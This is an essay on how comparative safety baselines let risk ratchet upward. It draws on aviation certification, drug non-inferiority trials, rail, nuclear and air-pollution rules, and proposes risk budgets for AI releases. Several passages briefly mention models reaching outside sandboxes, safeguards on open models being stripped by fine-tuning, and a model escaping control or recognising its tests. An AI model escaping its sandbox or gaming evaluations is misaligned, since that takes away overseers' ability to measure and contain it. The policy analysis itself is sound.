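Aviation regulators use a formal version of the hybrid argument. Before an airliner can enter service in the United States, its design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer that modifies the design can ask the FAA to amend the certificate, unless the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again.

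A modified aircraft must generally meet today's safety rules, but a part can keep its older approval if the change doesn't affect it. The whole aircraft can too if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant. A part that the change does affect need not meet the newest rule if applying it would add little safety or be impractical. A change automatically counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.

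The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending that certificate. Among other things, the MAX inherited an exception from parts of the newest rule on crew alerts. Pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator training.

The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward and higher. When the nose pitched up steeply, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the control column feel lighter than the rules allowed. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

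MCAS originally worked only at high speed. It activated only when sensors showed both a steep angle to the airflow and high acceleration, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration requirement. One faulty sensor could then trigger it repeatedly. Key FAA engineers, and the officials who approved pilot training, later told government inspectors that they hadn't known about the increase.

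Much of the system was already on earlier 737s, which had the same kind of sensor, a motor that moved the tail, and an emergency procedure for a tail that moved by itself. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the emergency and react within seconds. But a House of Representatives committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the outcome catastrophic. A real sensor failure also set off a stall warning and false speed readings, so the crew had several problems at once. They also didn't know about MCAS, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

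On earlier 737s, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor mostly produced false warnings. The sensor's safety record was good partly because it could not cause the plane to push its nose down. On the MAX, a faulty reading could make the flight-control software, MCAS, do so, which contributed to two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training for pilots.

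An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not assessed MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The panel recommended judging every change by its effect on the whole aircraft. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about the design and failure modes of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. Congress also required the FAA to re-examine how it amends certificates, but did not abolish the practice of amending them.

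Congress was less firm about inherited exceptions. The Act would have stopped the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. That month, Congress exempted the last two versions of the MAX in return for other safety improvements.

Aircraft engineers missed this interaction even though they have drawings that show which parts connect to which, and AI developers have no comparable drawings of their models.

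### Genetically modified food

Regulators of genetically modified food had trouble with an earlier step in the argument, deciding which differences matter. In 1993 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed assessing a modified food by its "substantial equivalence" to a conventional one. In practice, companies compared the nutrients and known toxins in the two crops, then tested any new protein separately.

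In *Nature* in 1999, Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer objected that nobody had defined how different a crop could be and still count as equivalent, and that chemical composition was a poor guide to toxicity. They wanted biological tests. They also noted that a company had compared ordinary soya with beans engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, but had not sprayed the engineered beans with it as farmers would. Glyphosate was known to change the beans' chemistry. OECD staff replied that the comparison was meant to identify what needed testing, not to replace a safety assessment.

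Comparing a new product with an existing one can work well as one step in a safety assessment. When the seed company Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into soya to improve it as animal feed, the new protein was an obvious change. Tests on people with nut allergies showed that it could trigger a reaction, and the company dropped the product. The EU had let companies sell some modified foods without a full assessment if they were substantially equivalent to existing foods. In 2003 it began requiring a full assessment, with the comparison as one step. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that modified foods on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones.

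## How small permitted increases add up

Suppose a rule lets each new model be up to 5 percent riskier than the one before it. If every release uses the whole margin, the risk after n releases is

R(n) = R(0) × 1.05ⁿ

where R(0) is the risk of the first model. By the fifteenth release the risk has slightly more than doubled, although no comparison along the way found an increase of more than 5 percent. This build-up, in which each approved model becomes the baseline for the next, is a ratchet.

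A margin in percentage points adds up in a straight line:

R(n) = R(0) + n × δ

If the first model fails 2 percent of the time and each release can be up to one percentage point worse than the previous one, the model ten releases later can fail 12 percent of the time. If the developer instead has to compare every release with the first model, using the same margin, no release can fail more than 3 percent of the time.

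| Releases after the first | 5 percent worse than the last model | 1 point worse than the last model | 5 percent worse than the first model | 1 point worse than the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6% | 7% | 2.1% | 3% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 12% | 2.1% | 3% |
| 15 | 4.2% | 17% | 2.1% | 3% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 22% | 2.1% | 3% |

### Four ways for risk to accumulate

These are worst cases, and a non-inferiority test makes them unlikely, because a model that is worse by the full margin has only a 1 in 40 chance of passing. With a one-point margin and 3,080 trials per model, a new model that fails 2.5 percent of the time has about a 25 percent chance of passing against an old model that fails 2 percent of the time. With 100,000 trials per model, a new model that fails 2.8 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance. Larger tests are less likely to fail a model that is as safe as the old one, but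 they also let a developer use up more of the margin.

Luck can also push the baseline up. Suppose the developer trains four versions of the new model, each with a true failure rate of 2.5 percent, and runs the smaller test separately on each. The chance that at least one passes is about 70 percent. To pass, a version needs a measured increase of less than about 0.26 points, so the published increase will be roughly half the true one or less. After five such releases, the true failure rate is 4.5 percent, while the published increases add up to less than 1.3 points. The developer would need more attempts each time, because the test gets harder to pass as the failure rate rises. Retesting each model when it becomes the baseline would reveal its true rate, but a rule that limits only the next increase would not correct for the rise that has already built up.

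Risk also accumulates when several developers each add a little. If ten companies each release a model that adds 5 percent to the industry's present risk, the total rises by half, though all ten can correctly report an increase of 5 percent. If they release one after another and each counts the earlier models in its baseline, the total rises by 63 percent. Risk also compounds faster with more companies. One company making three releases a year would take five years to make the fifteen releases that double the risk. Five companies releasing at that rate would take one year if each used the riskiest model on the market as its baseline.

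Finally, total harm can grow even if each model is safer per query than the last. Suppose that with each release, the harm per query falls by 10 percent and the number of queries rises by 50 percent. Total harm is then multiplied by 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35, with each release. After five releases, the harm per query is 41 percent lower, but total harm is about four and a half times as high. Comparing each release with the first wouldn't catch this, because the harm per query has fallen. For everyday mistakes, the extra use may justify the extra harm, as it does with road travel, but catastrophic harm is much harder to justify.

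### Simulations of biocreep

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem, which they call biocreep, since at least 2003. Drug B can pass a non-inferiority trial against drug A despite being slightly worse, and drug C can then pass against B in the same way. If this continues, the series could end with a drug that works no better than a placebo.

To find out when this would happen, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of eleven trials, with 1,000 chains for each combination of settings. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo suffered the outcome the drug was meant to prevent, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Each of the next ten trials compared a new drug with the current standard, and the new drug had to keep at least half of the standard's benefit.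 The researchers called a drug ineffective if the rate on the placebo was at most 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and harmful if the rate on the placebo was lower than the rate on the drug.

They varied the quality of the new drugs, the size of the trials and whether a drug's effect stayed constant from one trial to the next. In some simulations, the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell steadily from 95 percent to 45 percent, as might happen if patients helped by existing drugs stopped volunteering for trials. The figures below are the highest rates they found when the average quality of new drugs stayed the same throughout a chain and the analysis allowed for uncertainty about the old drug's effect.

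| Conditions | Chains that approved an ineffective drug | Chains that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| The share falls steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |

When effects stayed constant, fewer than 2 percent of chains led to approval of an ineffective drug in most settings, and larger trials reduced this further. Larger trials helped much less when the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily. Even with five times as many patients reaching the outcome, up to 10.2 percent of chains led to approval of an ineffective drug. Analyses that ignored the uncertainty about the old drug's effect had much worse results, with an ineffective drug approved in up to 48 percent of chains and a harmful one in up to 36 percent. Deliberately choosing the comparison drug that gave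 an ineffective new drug the best chance of approval made almost no difference.

Luck in the first trial mattered. In one setting with a steady fall, the first drug's estimated ratio averaged about 1.93 in the chains that later approved an ineffective drug, compared with 1.74 in the others. The true ratio was no more than 1.5. An inflated first estimate made every later drug look better than it was, because the researchers calculated each drug's benefit over placebo by adding up the links in the chain.

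The result most relevant to AI came from varying the new drugs' average effect, while the share of patients who could benefit again fell steadily. When the new drugs were on average about 10 percent weaker than the first drug, measured on the ratio, none of the 1,000 chains included the approval of an ineffective drug. When they were on average weaker than the current standard by the same amount, 23 percent of chains did, even with the correct analysis. When they were on average as good as the current standard, 0.2 percent did. Creep therefore depended heavily on whether each new product tended to be a little worse than the one before it. AI developers often build a new model from the previous one or train it in a similar way, so any tendency for new models to be worse would be relative to the latest model, not the first.

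*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015), however, finds that the risk of approving a harmful drug may be great even if effects never change. Under its stricter definition, a drug is harmful if it keeps too little of the existing drug's benefit. A new antibiotic for pneumonia would count if it were meaningfully worse than the best one available. The two studies don't really conflict, since a drug can fall well short of the best treatment and still be much better than a placebo.

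Poorly run trials add to the danger, because participants who take the other group's treatment make the two groups look more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of participants do this, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. The AI counterpart would be a test in which the same outside filter blocks most of the harmful answers from both models.

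### Biocreep in real trials

Published non-inferiority trials show little sign of a general decline in how well treatments work. Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues (2010), in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, combined 175 comparisons from 170 trials. The median margin allowed the new treatment up to 31 percent more bad outcomes than the old one. On average, bad outcomes were about as common with the new treatments as with the old (relative risk 0.994; 95 percent interval, 0.978 to 1.010). Of the new treatments found to be non-inferior, 58 percent did slightly better than the old one.

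Soonawala and colleagues couldn't rule out that journals may be less likely to publish trials in which the new treatment did badly. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, reduced this problem by starting from a public register of trials and finding results for 63 of the 74 completed ones. They too found that the new treatments were slightly better on average. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, examined the FDA's use of non-inferiority trials between 2002 and 2009 and found no evidence of biocreep, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010).

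An average across many diseases could still hide a decline in one of them. In *Do non-inferiority trials of reduced intensity therapies show reduced effects?*, Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2018) identified 36 comparisons where the new treatment was the old one at a lower intensity. The results favoured the old treatment in 78 percent of these, against 40 percent of other comparisons. On average, the reduced treatments did 2.5 percentage points worse than the old ones, while the other new treatments did 0.7 points better. Aberegg and colleagues call this suggestive evidence of biocreep. The study shows a loss at single steps but doesn't follow any treatment through a series of them.

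The margins offer limited protection. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials to simulate what would happen if 69 percent of new treatments were worse than the old ones. On average, 52 percent of the treatments that passed would still be worse. Real trials therefore probably have a good record more because of which treatments companies chose to test than because of the tests themselves, since a company seldom spends millions on a drug it expects to be worse than the existing one.

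Some doctors still worry about fields with many generations of similar products. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found comparisons of stents and valves that allowed the relative risk to rise above 1.5. If three generations each used a margin of 1.5, the last could have 3.4 times the original rate of complications. The review warns of this but doesn't report that it has happened.

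For AI, the medical evidence suggests checking whether new models tend to be safer or riskier than their predecessors on each hazard. Developers try to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably, so creep on refusals may be no worse than it was for most drugs. But they also try to make models more capable, which pushes every release toward greater risk in areas such as hacking. A cheaper version of an existing model most closely resembles the reduced-intensity treatments.

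### Whether AI companies' standards are slipping

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that accumulated risk could become unacceptable, but it bases the warning on the wording of company policies and doesn't measure risk across successive models. The best evidence that standards are slipping comes from changes to those policies. This evidence is indirect, because a company can loosen a policy without any increase in measured risk.

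*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the old and new versions of two companies' policies that changed during the study. In February 2025 xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but it dropped the promise in its August version. Under the August version, xAI also "may" notify law enforcement, whereas the earlier version committed it to do so immediately.

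In September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced a fixed baseline in one of its thresholds with one that could rise as AI speeds up research. The threshold had concerned AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates". If AI has already sped up research by 2027, a company could count that faster pace as historical, and the next model would have to speed research up further to cross the threshold. The same revision made updates to safety cases optional and merged two cyber thresholds into one.

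Neither company gave a clear justification, which according to the study makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has weakened a commitment or sensibly corrected it. A company may have learned that a threshold was badly designed, or it may have tightened its internal practice while simplifying the public document.

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy and usually gives reasons, which makes it easier to tell a correction from a weakening of the standard. In October 2024, after finishing one round of evaluations three days late, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change looks like a correction, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability, but it also lets a model go untested for twice as long.

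The threshold for automated AI research is a harder case, because Anthropic changed it while its models were getting close. In March 2025, the company split the threshold into two levels, the lower of which was fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that level, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new version referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, and an April update specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of researchers. Anthropic described the April change as a clarification. But a model would probably reach this threshold later than one based on productivity, because researchers could become twice as productive and still have to wait for computing power.

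But Anthropic also tightened its practice as its models approached the old threshold. Crossing it would have required a written case on the risks of misaligned models. The company had already promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and the new policy's Risk Reports cover all of the company's deployed models.

One way to tell whether a company is correcting a standard or loosening it is to ask whether its reason concerns the danger or the difficulty of complying. The February rewrite was both a correction and a loosening by that test. The company said that the thresholds were ambiguous, which concerns how danger is measured, and that one company couldn't provide the required safeguards alone, which concerns compliance. Timing also matters, because a company that revises a threshold before testing a model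 can't be reacting to the result. A company that revises it afterwards could remove much of the doubt by publishing how the model would have fared under the old wording.

Some companies have loosened important commitments, and Anthropic did so as its models approached a threshold. This does not show a ratchet in the strict sense, in which companies approve each model by comparing it with the last and the risk compounds. Showing that would require measuring successive models on the same scale.

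### When each model is safer than the last

A moving baseline can also work in the public's favour. Suppose each release carries 10 percent less risk than the one before. After ten releases, the risk is 35 percent of the original. If a rule allows a 5 percent increase over the latest model, the next release can have at most 37 percent of the original risk. If the same 5 percent were measured from the first model, the limit would be 105 percent, nearly three times as high.

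Given Anthropic's sandbox results, a margin of one percentage point would allow a new model to reach outside its sandbox in 40 percent of scenarios if the baseline were Mythos 5, but in only 4.1 percent if it were Mythos 5.2.

In Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations, approved drugs got better over time when the quality of new drugs varied widely, so that a few were much better than the original. A chain of AI models can therefore improve on its own if developers sometimes produce much safer models and adopt those as the new standard.

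A rule that allows small increases still lets developers undo the improvement gradually. If each release raises risk by 5 percent, risk that had fallen to 35 percent of its starting level could return to the starting level in 22 releases. The 2015 simulation study recommends always comparing a new treatment with the best one available. For AI models, the equivalent would be to compare each release with the safest earlier model on each hazard, even when that model is several releases old.

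## Fixed anchors and limits on total added risk

Comparing each release with the safest earlier model keeps a developer from gradually undoing a safety improvement. But it doesn't limit how many models the industry releases, and it works only while somebody can still test the old model. Regulators of railways, nuclear plants and air pollution have faced both problems for decades, and their solutions and failures carry over well to AI.

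### A baseline that never moves

A fixed anchor keeps the accepted level of risk from rising each time a new model becomes the baseline. But to enforce a 2023 anchor in 2030, a regulator needs a working copy of the 2023 model. That is easy to get if the model has open weights, but a closed model is available only if its developer has kept the weights and the software that runs them.

Tests also stop being useful over time, and the old model may score zero on a harder replacement. Statisticians have the same problem when goods in a price index disappear from shops, and they link the old basket to the new one by pricing both in the same month. Suppose the anchor succeeded in 2 percent of attacks on the old test, and a later model succeeds in 10 percent on the old test and 5 percent on the new one. If the new test is harder by the same factor for both models, the anchor's equivalent on the new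 test is 1 percent. If each link has an independent error of about 10 percent, a chain of five has an error of about 22 percent.

To keep the gains when models become safer, a regulator can let the anchor move down but never up:

R(new) ≤ min(R(0), R(1), …, R(n)) + δ

The minimum can't exceed R(0), so the limit never rises above R(0) + δ, and it falls whenever somebody releases a safer model. But the regulator should retest the record holder before relying on its score. If ten models all fail 2 percent of the time and each goes through 3,080 trials, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 1.6 percent, which is below the true rate of every model. A developer may also hold back a safety improvement if it expects to have to match it forever.

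### Margins of zero or less

In principle, a margin of zero stops risk from accumulating, since no release may be worse than the last. But in a non-inferiority test, it requires the developer to show that the new model is safer. A model exactly as safe as the old one has a 1 in 40 chance of passing, however large the test. If the old model fails 2 percent of the time, a new one needs a true failure rate of about 1.1 percent to have an 80 percent chance of passing with 3,080 trials per model, or about 1.8 percent with 100,000.

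A negative margin, which requires an improvement, makes sense when use is growing. If the number of queries rises by 50 percent with each release, harm per query has to fall by a third to keep total harm constant.

French rail law sets a margin of zero through the GAMAB principle, also called GAME. Under a 2017 decree, any new or modified metro, tram or similar system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. *Mixing mainline and urban systems* (2018) explains that the same principle sets the highest acceptable risk for main lines. The decree contains no failure rate or confidence level, but it requires the comparison to account for changes in engineering practice, so the baseline improves as standards do.

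STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state's technical service for guided transport, lets builders show equivalence by following current standards, comparing the system with one already running, or analysing each potential accident explicitly. A builder who chooses comparison needs a reference system with a good operating record that state inspectors accept. The builder must also justify its claim to have listed every difference between the two systems, and document the whole new system as well as those differences.

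STRMTG restricts what counts towards "overall". A builder can't make up for a higher risk of derailment or fire, which can kill many people at once, by reducing collisions with pedestrians. It also can't take credit for passengers who would otherwise have travelled by road, because allowing this would inevitably make future systems less safe. An AI company claims much the same credit when it defends weaker safeguards on the grounds that its users could turn to a more dangerous competitor.

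The principle's main weakness is that builders don't really measure overall safety. STRMTG considers a purely numerical demonstration unsuitable for a whole system because too many factors interact, and it prefers evidence that each part meets current standards. The principle also sets no limit on total risk. A city that doubles its tram network at the same level of safety can expect roughly twice as many accidents.

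The builder of a design with no comparable predecessor has to analyse its risks against a safety target fixed beforehand. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) describes a similar rule for automated road transport, where a specific safety study can replace the missing comparison. EU railway law gives a figure for some technical equipment. If a failure could lead directly to a disaster, the company need not reduce the risk further once it shows that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. European transport regulators fall back on a demonstration of safety in absolute terms when technology is new, as it usually is in frontier AI.

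### A ceiling above the comparisons

An absolute limit, L, on total risk can catch risks that the comparisons allow, but only if someone has set L and can estimate the total. US nuclear plants have both a limit and a way to estimate the total. Their owners build a probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to model sequences of events that could end in an accident. The main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of times per year that the reactor's core is seriously damaged.

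The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how the agency judges a proposed change to a plant. The NRC first issued it in 1998 and has revised it three times.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the change |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
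| Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

For accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can get away, every figure is ten times lower. Besides meeting the numerical limits, the owner must keep adequate backup systems and safety margins, and monitor the equipment afterwards.

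The two boundaries are 1 percent and 10 percent of the ceiling, so the owner has to supply more evidence as a change uses up more of the permitted total. An AI regulator could copy that structure by approving minor updates on a comparison alone, asking for an estimate of total risk before larger ones, and refusing the largest.

Small changes can add up. Fifty changes that each add 0.9 in a million would raise a plant's core damage frequency by 4.5 in 100,000, more than four times the largest single increase the NRC would normally consider. The NRC therefore asks owners to report the calculated effect of every approved change that their risk model doesn't yet include. If a result comes close to the limits, the owner also has to discuss the cumulative effect of past changes and the trend. The guide has no separate numerical limit on the sum, so people have to notice the pattern themselves.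 If there are signs that a plant's core damage frequency is well above the 1 in 10,000 ceiling, the NRC expects its owner to look for ways to reduce the risk instead of adding to it.

The NRC acknowledges the other weaknesses. It calls its boundaries indicative and says that nobody can yet calculate how much a badly run organisation raises a plant's risk. The guide is also voluntary, so owners may justify a change in some other way. The ceiling applies to each reactor, so building more reactors would raise the total risk without breaking any rule. A hundred reactors at the limit would together suffer core damage about once a century. A ceiling for each AI model would likewise not limit the total risk from all models.

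### A shared allowance for air pollution

A ceiling can also encourage people to add risk until they reach it. US clean-air law addresses this where the air is already cleaner than national standards require. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* explains that a fixed allowance for additional pollution, called an increment, keeps the air in these areas from deteriorating to the national limit.

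The baseline is the concentration of a pollutant when the first company applies to build a large new source, such as a power plant, in the area. All later sources share the increment above it. The eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the current federal rule, sets increments for three classes of area. Class I includes large national parks and wilderness areas, most other places start in Class II, and states can move some of them to Class III to allow more industry.

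| Maximum increase (micrograms per cubic metre) | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide, annual average | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Sulphur dioxide, 24 hours | 5 | 91 | 182 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, annual average | 2.5 | 25 | 50 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5), annual average | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The annual national limit for nitrogen dioxide is about 100 micrograms. A Class II area that starts at 15 can rise only to 40, however many factories are built there. One that starts at 90 can rise only to 100, because the national limit still applies. Each applicant must show that its emissions, together with all other increases and reductions, would not exceed either limit. It must also install the best available pollution controls, even if much of the increment is unused.

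On paper, this program is the cumulative risk budget that AI lacks. Stensvaag (2006), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, studied how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had run it for 30 years and found it much looser in practice. Officials rarely measured the baseline or wrote it down, so there was no local ceiling to check the air against. They relied instead on computer models of emissions. The EPA argued that monitoring was often inaccurate, expensive or of little practical use, but an appeals court ruled in 1979 that Congress had required it.

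The way emissions were counted favoured growth. In an EPA example, factory A has a permit to emit 600 tons of sulphur dioxide a year but has lately emitted about 300. When factory B applies for a permit, it may count A's emissions as 300. A can then go back up to 600, so the two factories together could exceed the increment while obeying their permits.

Allocation was mostly first come, first served. In one case the EPA approved a looser state rule that was predicted to use 87.3 micrograms of a daily allowance of 91. New York, by contrast, normally limited any one project to 25 percent of the available annual increment. Small sources could also use up the increment. In Alaska they could get permits even if they would push the area over it, and the EPA expected the state to correct the excess later.

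Stensvaag calls these conclusions impressionistic because they rest on published rules and notices. The rules have also changed a little. A 2013 court ruling ended an exemption from monitoring fine particles. Stensvaag proposes measuring each baseline, adding the increment and publishing the resulting ceiling. Companies that had relied on a model in good faith could keep their permits, but the next applicant would have to account for the pollution actually in the air.

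### Full reassessments and expiry dates

Between full reassessments, a regulator can let developers rely on comparisons. With three releases a year and a 5 percent margin, risk can grow by at most 16 percent between annual reviews, as long as each review measures risk against the original limit. If reviewers ask only whether risk has grown much since last year, the review becomes another comparison. Events can also prompt a reassessment. Under the EU Code, for example, a provider has six months to act once its reference model stops being safe.

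An expiry date would stop developers from relying on a reference model whose safeguards attackers have since learned to defeat. But it would also push them towards newer baselines, which may be riskier. A regulator can avoid this by retiring the old model but keeping the limit based on it, or by accepting a replacement only after a full assessment. Both options take expert time, so an overstretched regulator will be tempted to extend the old approvals instead.

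### A budget for AI-assisted cyberattacks

Suppose a regulator sets a budget for the damage that cyberattacks do in a year. The anchor is the damage attackers would do now if they had only the AI models that were public at the end of 2023. The allowance is $5 billion a year above that, or about 1 percent of the $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime. Each release uses up

charge = D(with the new model) − D(without it)

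where D is yearly damage, given all the other models on the market. Because each calculation starts where the last one ended, the charges always add up to the total increase over the anchor.

Two companies, A and B, make four releases. The figures, in billions of dollars a year, are invented.

| Release | Total above the anchor | Charge | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, through A's own interface | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
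| B1, through B's own interface | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A2, replacing A1 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B2, open weights, safeguards intact | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

All four models fit within the limit, but a fifth that added $300 million would not. A rule that compared each release only with what was already available, with a margin of $3 billion, would allow the fifth, sixth and seventh.

The charges depend on the order of release. A1 and B1 are about equally dangerous, and either would add $2.5 billion on its own. B1 adds little only because attackers already have A1. If B had released its model first, A would have paid the $0.5 billion. The regulator could instead average over both orders, a method that economists call the Shapley value, and charge each company $1.5 billion. That is fairer, but the regulator would have to estimate the damage from combinations of models that were never on the market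 together.

It can't even estimate the damage from the combination that is. The number of attempts, N, and the harm per success, h, no longer cancel, because the budget is in dollars. If the $4.2 billion total after A2 could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true total is between $1.4 billion and $12.6 billion. The companies may have used anywhere from less than a third of the allowance to two and a half times the allowance. Crime statistics are too imprecise to settle the question, because the uncertainty range for worldwide cybercrime is 180 times as wide as the whole budget. The regulator would have to rely on modelling, as the EPA did.

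A more practical budget would use something testers can measure, such as the share of simulated attacks that succeed when skilled people try to get past the safeguards. If attacks using the 2023 models succeed 2 percent of the time, the regulator could cap the success rate with the best tools on the market at 5 percent. This budget doesn't require N or h. It would miss any growth in the number of attackers, so the regulator would need a second indicator, such as the number of accounts that developers ban for attempted attacks.

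### Thresholds and budgets proposed for AI

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar way to translate harm into measurable quantities. It starts with a risk tolerance, the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. The paper's example is at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Developers then use expert estimates to derive pairs of thresholds, one for the model's capabilities and one for how well safeguards must work once the model reaches the first threshold.

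If a risk tolerance allows one success per 100 harmful requests, a model that can complete 20 percent of the attacks needs safeguards that block 95 percent of requests, and one that can complete 50 percent needs safeguards that block 98 percent. Campos and colleagues warn that without a defined tolerance, risk can keep rising while safeguards become increasingly inadequate. They found no AI developer that had set one explicitly.

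*CENTRY* (2026) comes closest to a literal budget. It divides a system's maximum risk into shares for data, hardware and models,

B = B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models)

and continually updates an estimate of how much each has used. Continual updating is a real advantage over a single calculation at release, since attackers keep learning. But these shares belong to parts of one system, so they don't help to divide an allowance between companies. The capability tiers that OpenAI and others use have the same limitation, because any number of models can sit in the same tier. Ziosi and colleagues list the tracking of marginal risk across the whole market among the field's open problems.

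### Who would divide the allowance

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as aviation regulators do. Current laws don't assign that task to anyone. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify what they claim, and it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A verifier can find that company B misreported its risk, but it can't order B to wait on the grounds that company A has already used the allowance.

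If the regulator served companies in order of arrival, they would race to release dangerous models. Equal shares would give every firm an allowance just for existing, and might encourage large firms to split. An auction would at least make companies pay for the risk they create, but the money would go to the government rather than to the hospitals that are attacked. New York's 25 percent cap is probably the best starting point. With a limit of $1.25 billion on any one release, company A would have had to halve the risk of A1 before releasing it, leaving more room for other companies.

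Several countries would also have to share the budget, since attackers can use a model from anywhere. In disputes between US states, the EPA has limited each state to half of the increment at the border. It could impose this limit because it had authority over both states, but no agency has such authority over both American and Chinese AI companies.

### When an open model uses up the allowance

B2's charge of $0.7 billion assumes that its safeguards stay in place, but removing such safeguards often takes very little computing power, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If people removed B2's safeguards within a week and the total rose to $7 billion, the industry would be $2 billion over budget, and nobody could recall the model.

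The regulator could refuse every later release that adds any risk. That would punish companies that did nothing wrong, and it would achieve little, since attackers already have B2. It could raise the allowance to $7 billion, but then a careless release would have moved the baseline for everyone, which the fixed anchor was supposed to prevent. It could also require cuts elsewhere, for example by making B pay to repair widely used software until the expected damage falls by $2 billion. This is the most attractive of the three options if it works, but it relies on another estimate that nobody can check.

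Charging for the worst case before release would be much better. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss shows how a developer can test an open model with its safeguards removed. On that basis, B2's charge would have been $2.8 billion, and the regulator would have refused B2 because only $0.8 billion was left. The EPA could similarly have avoided its trouble with factory A by counting the 600 tons the permit allowed instead of the 300 that A actually emitted.

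A regulator can't deduct a model's added risk from the allowance in advance if the developer is outside its jurisdiction. If a foreign open model takes the total over the limit, the regulator should record the overrun and leave any decision to raise the limit to the legislature or whichever body set it. A higher limit may well be sensible, but the body that sets it should have to defend it in public.

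### Whether a budget needs an absolute demonstration after all

A developer could fairly object that a budget brings back the problem comparative standards were meant to avoid. Staying within the budget doesn't show that AI is safe unless R(anchor) + budget ≤ L, and a budget in dollars also requires N and h.

That is true, but a budget can also support a more modest claim. A legislature may limit how much worse companies make cyberattacks than they would be with the AI of 2023, without proving that the risk people were living with in 2023 was acceptable. When the budget is a cap on test results, the regulator can enforce it without knowing R(anchor) or L. If somebody later assesses the anchor's absolute risk, every developer can rely on that assessment without repeating it for each release.

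Regulators who set no overall budget still implicitly choose a number. A $3 billion margin for each release, with no overall limit, permits $36 billion of additional damage in a year with 12 releases, and regulators would have accepted that total without stating it. An absolute limit can also be derived from a comparison. The NRC based its ceiling on a safety goal that nuclear plants should add no more than about 0.1 percent to the other risks people face.

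The objection is right about hazards that didn't exist at the anchor date, because any limit on the risk added since then is an absolute limit. If the hazard is a model escaping human control, even a budget of 1 in 10,000 per year would be far too small to check against experience, and a cap on test results does little to help if the model can recognise the tests. A developer whose model might be able to escape has to make the safety case for that model directly.
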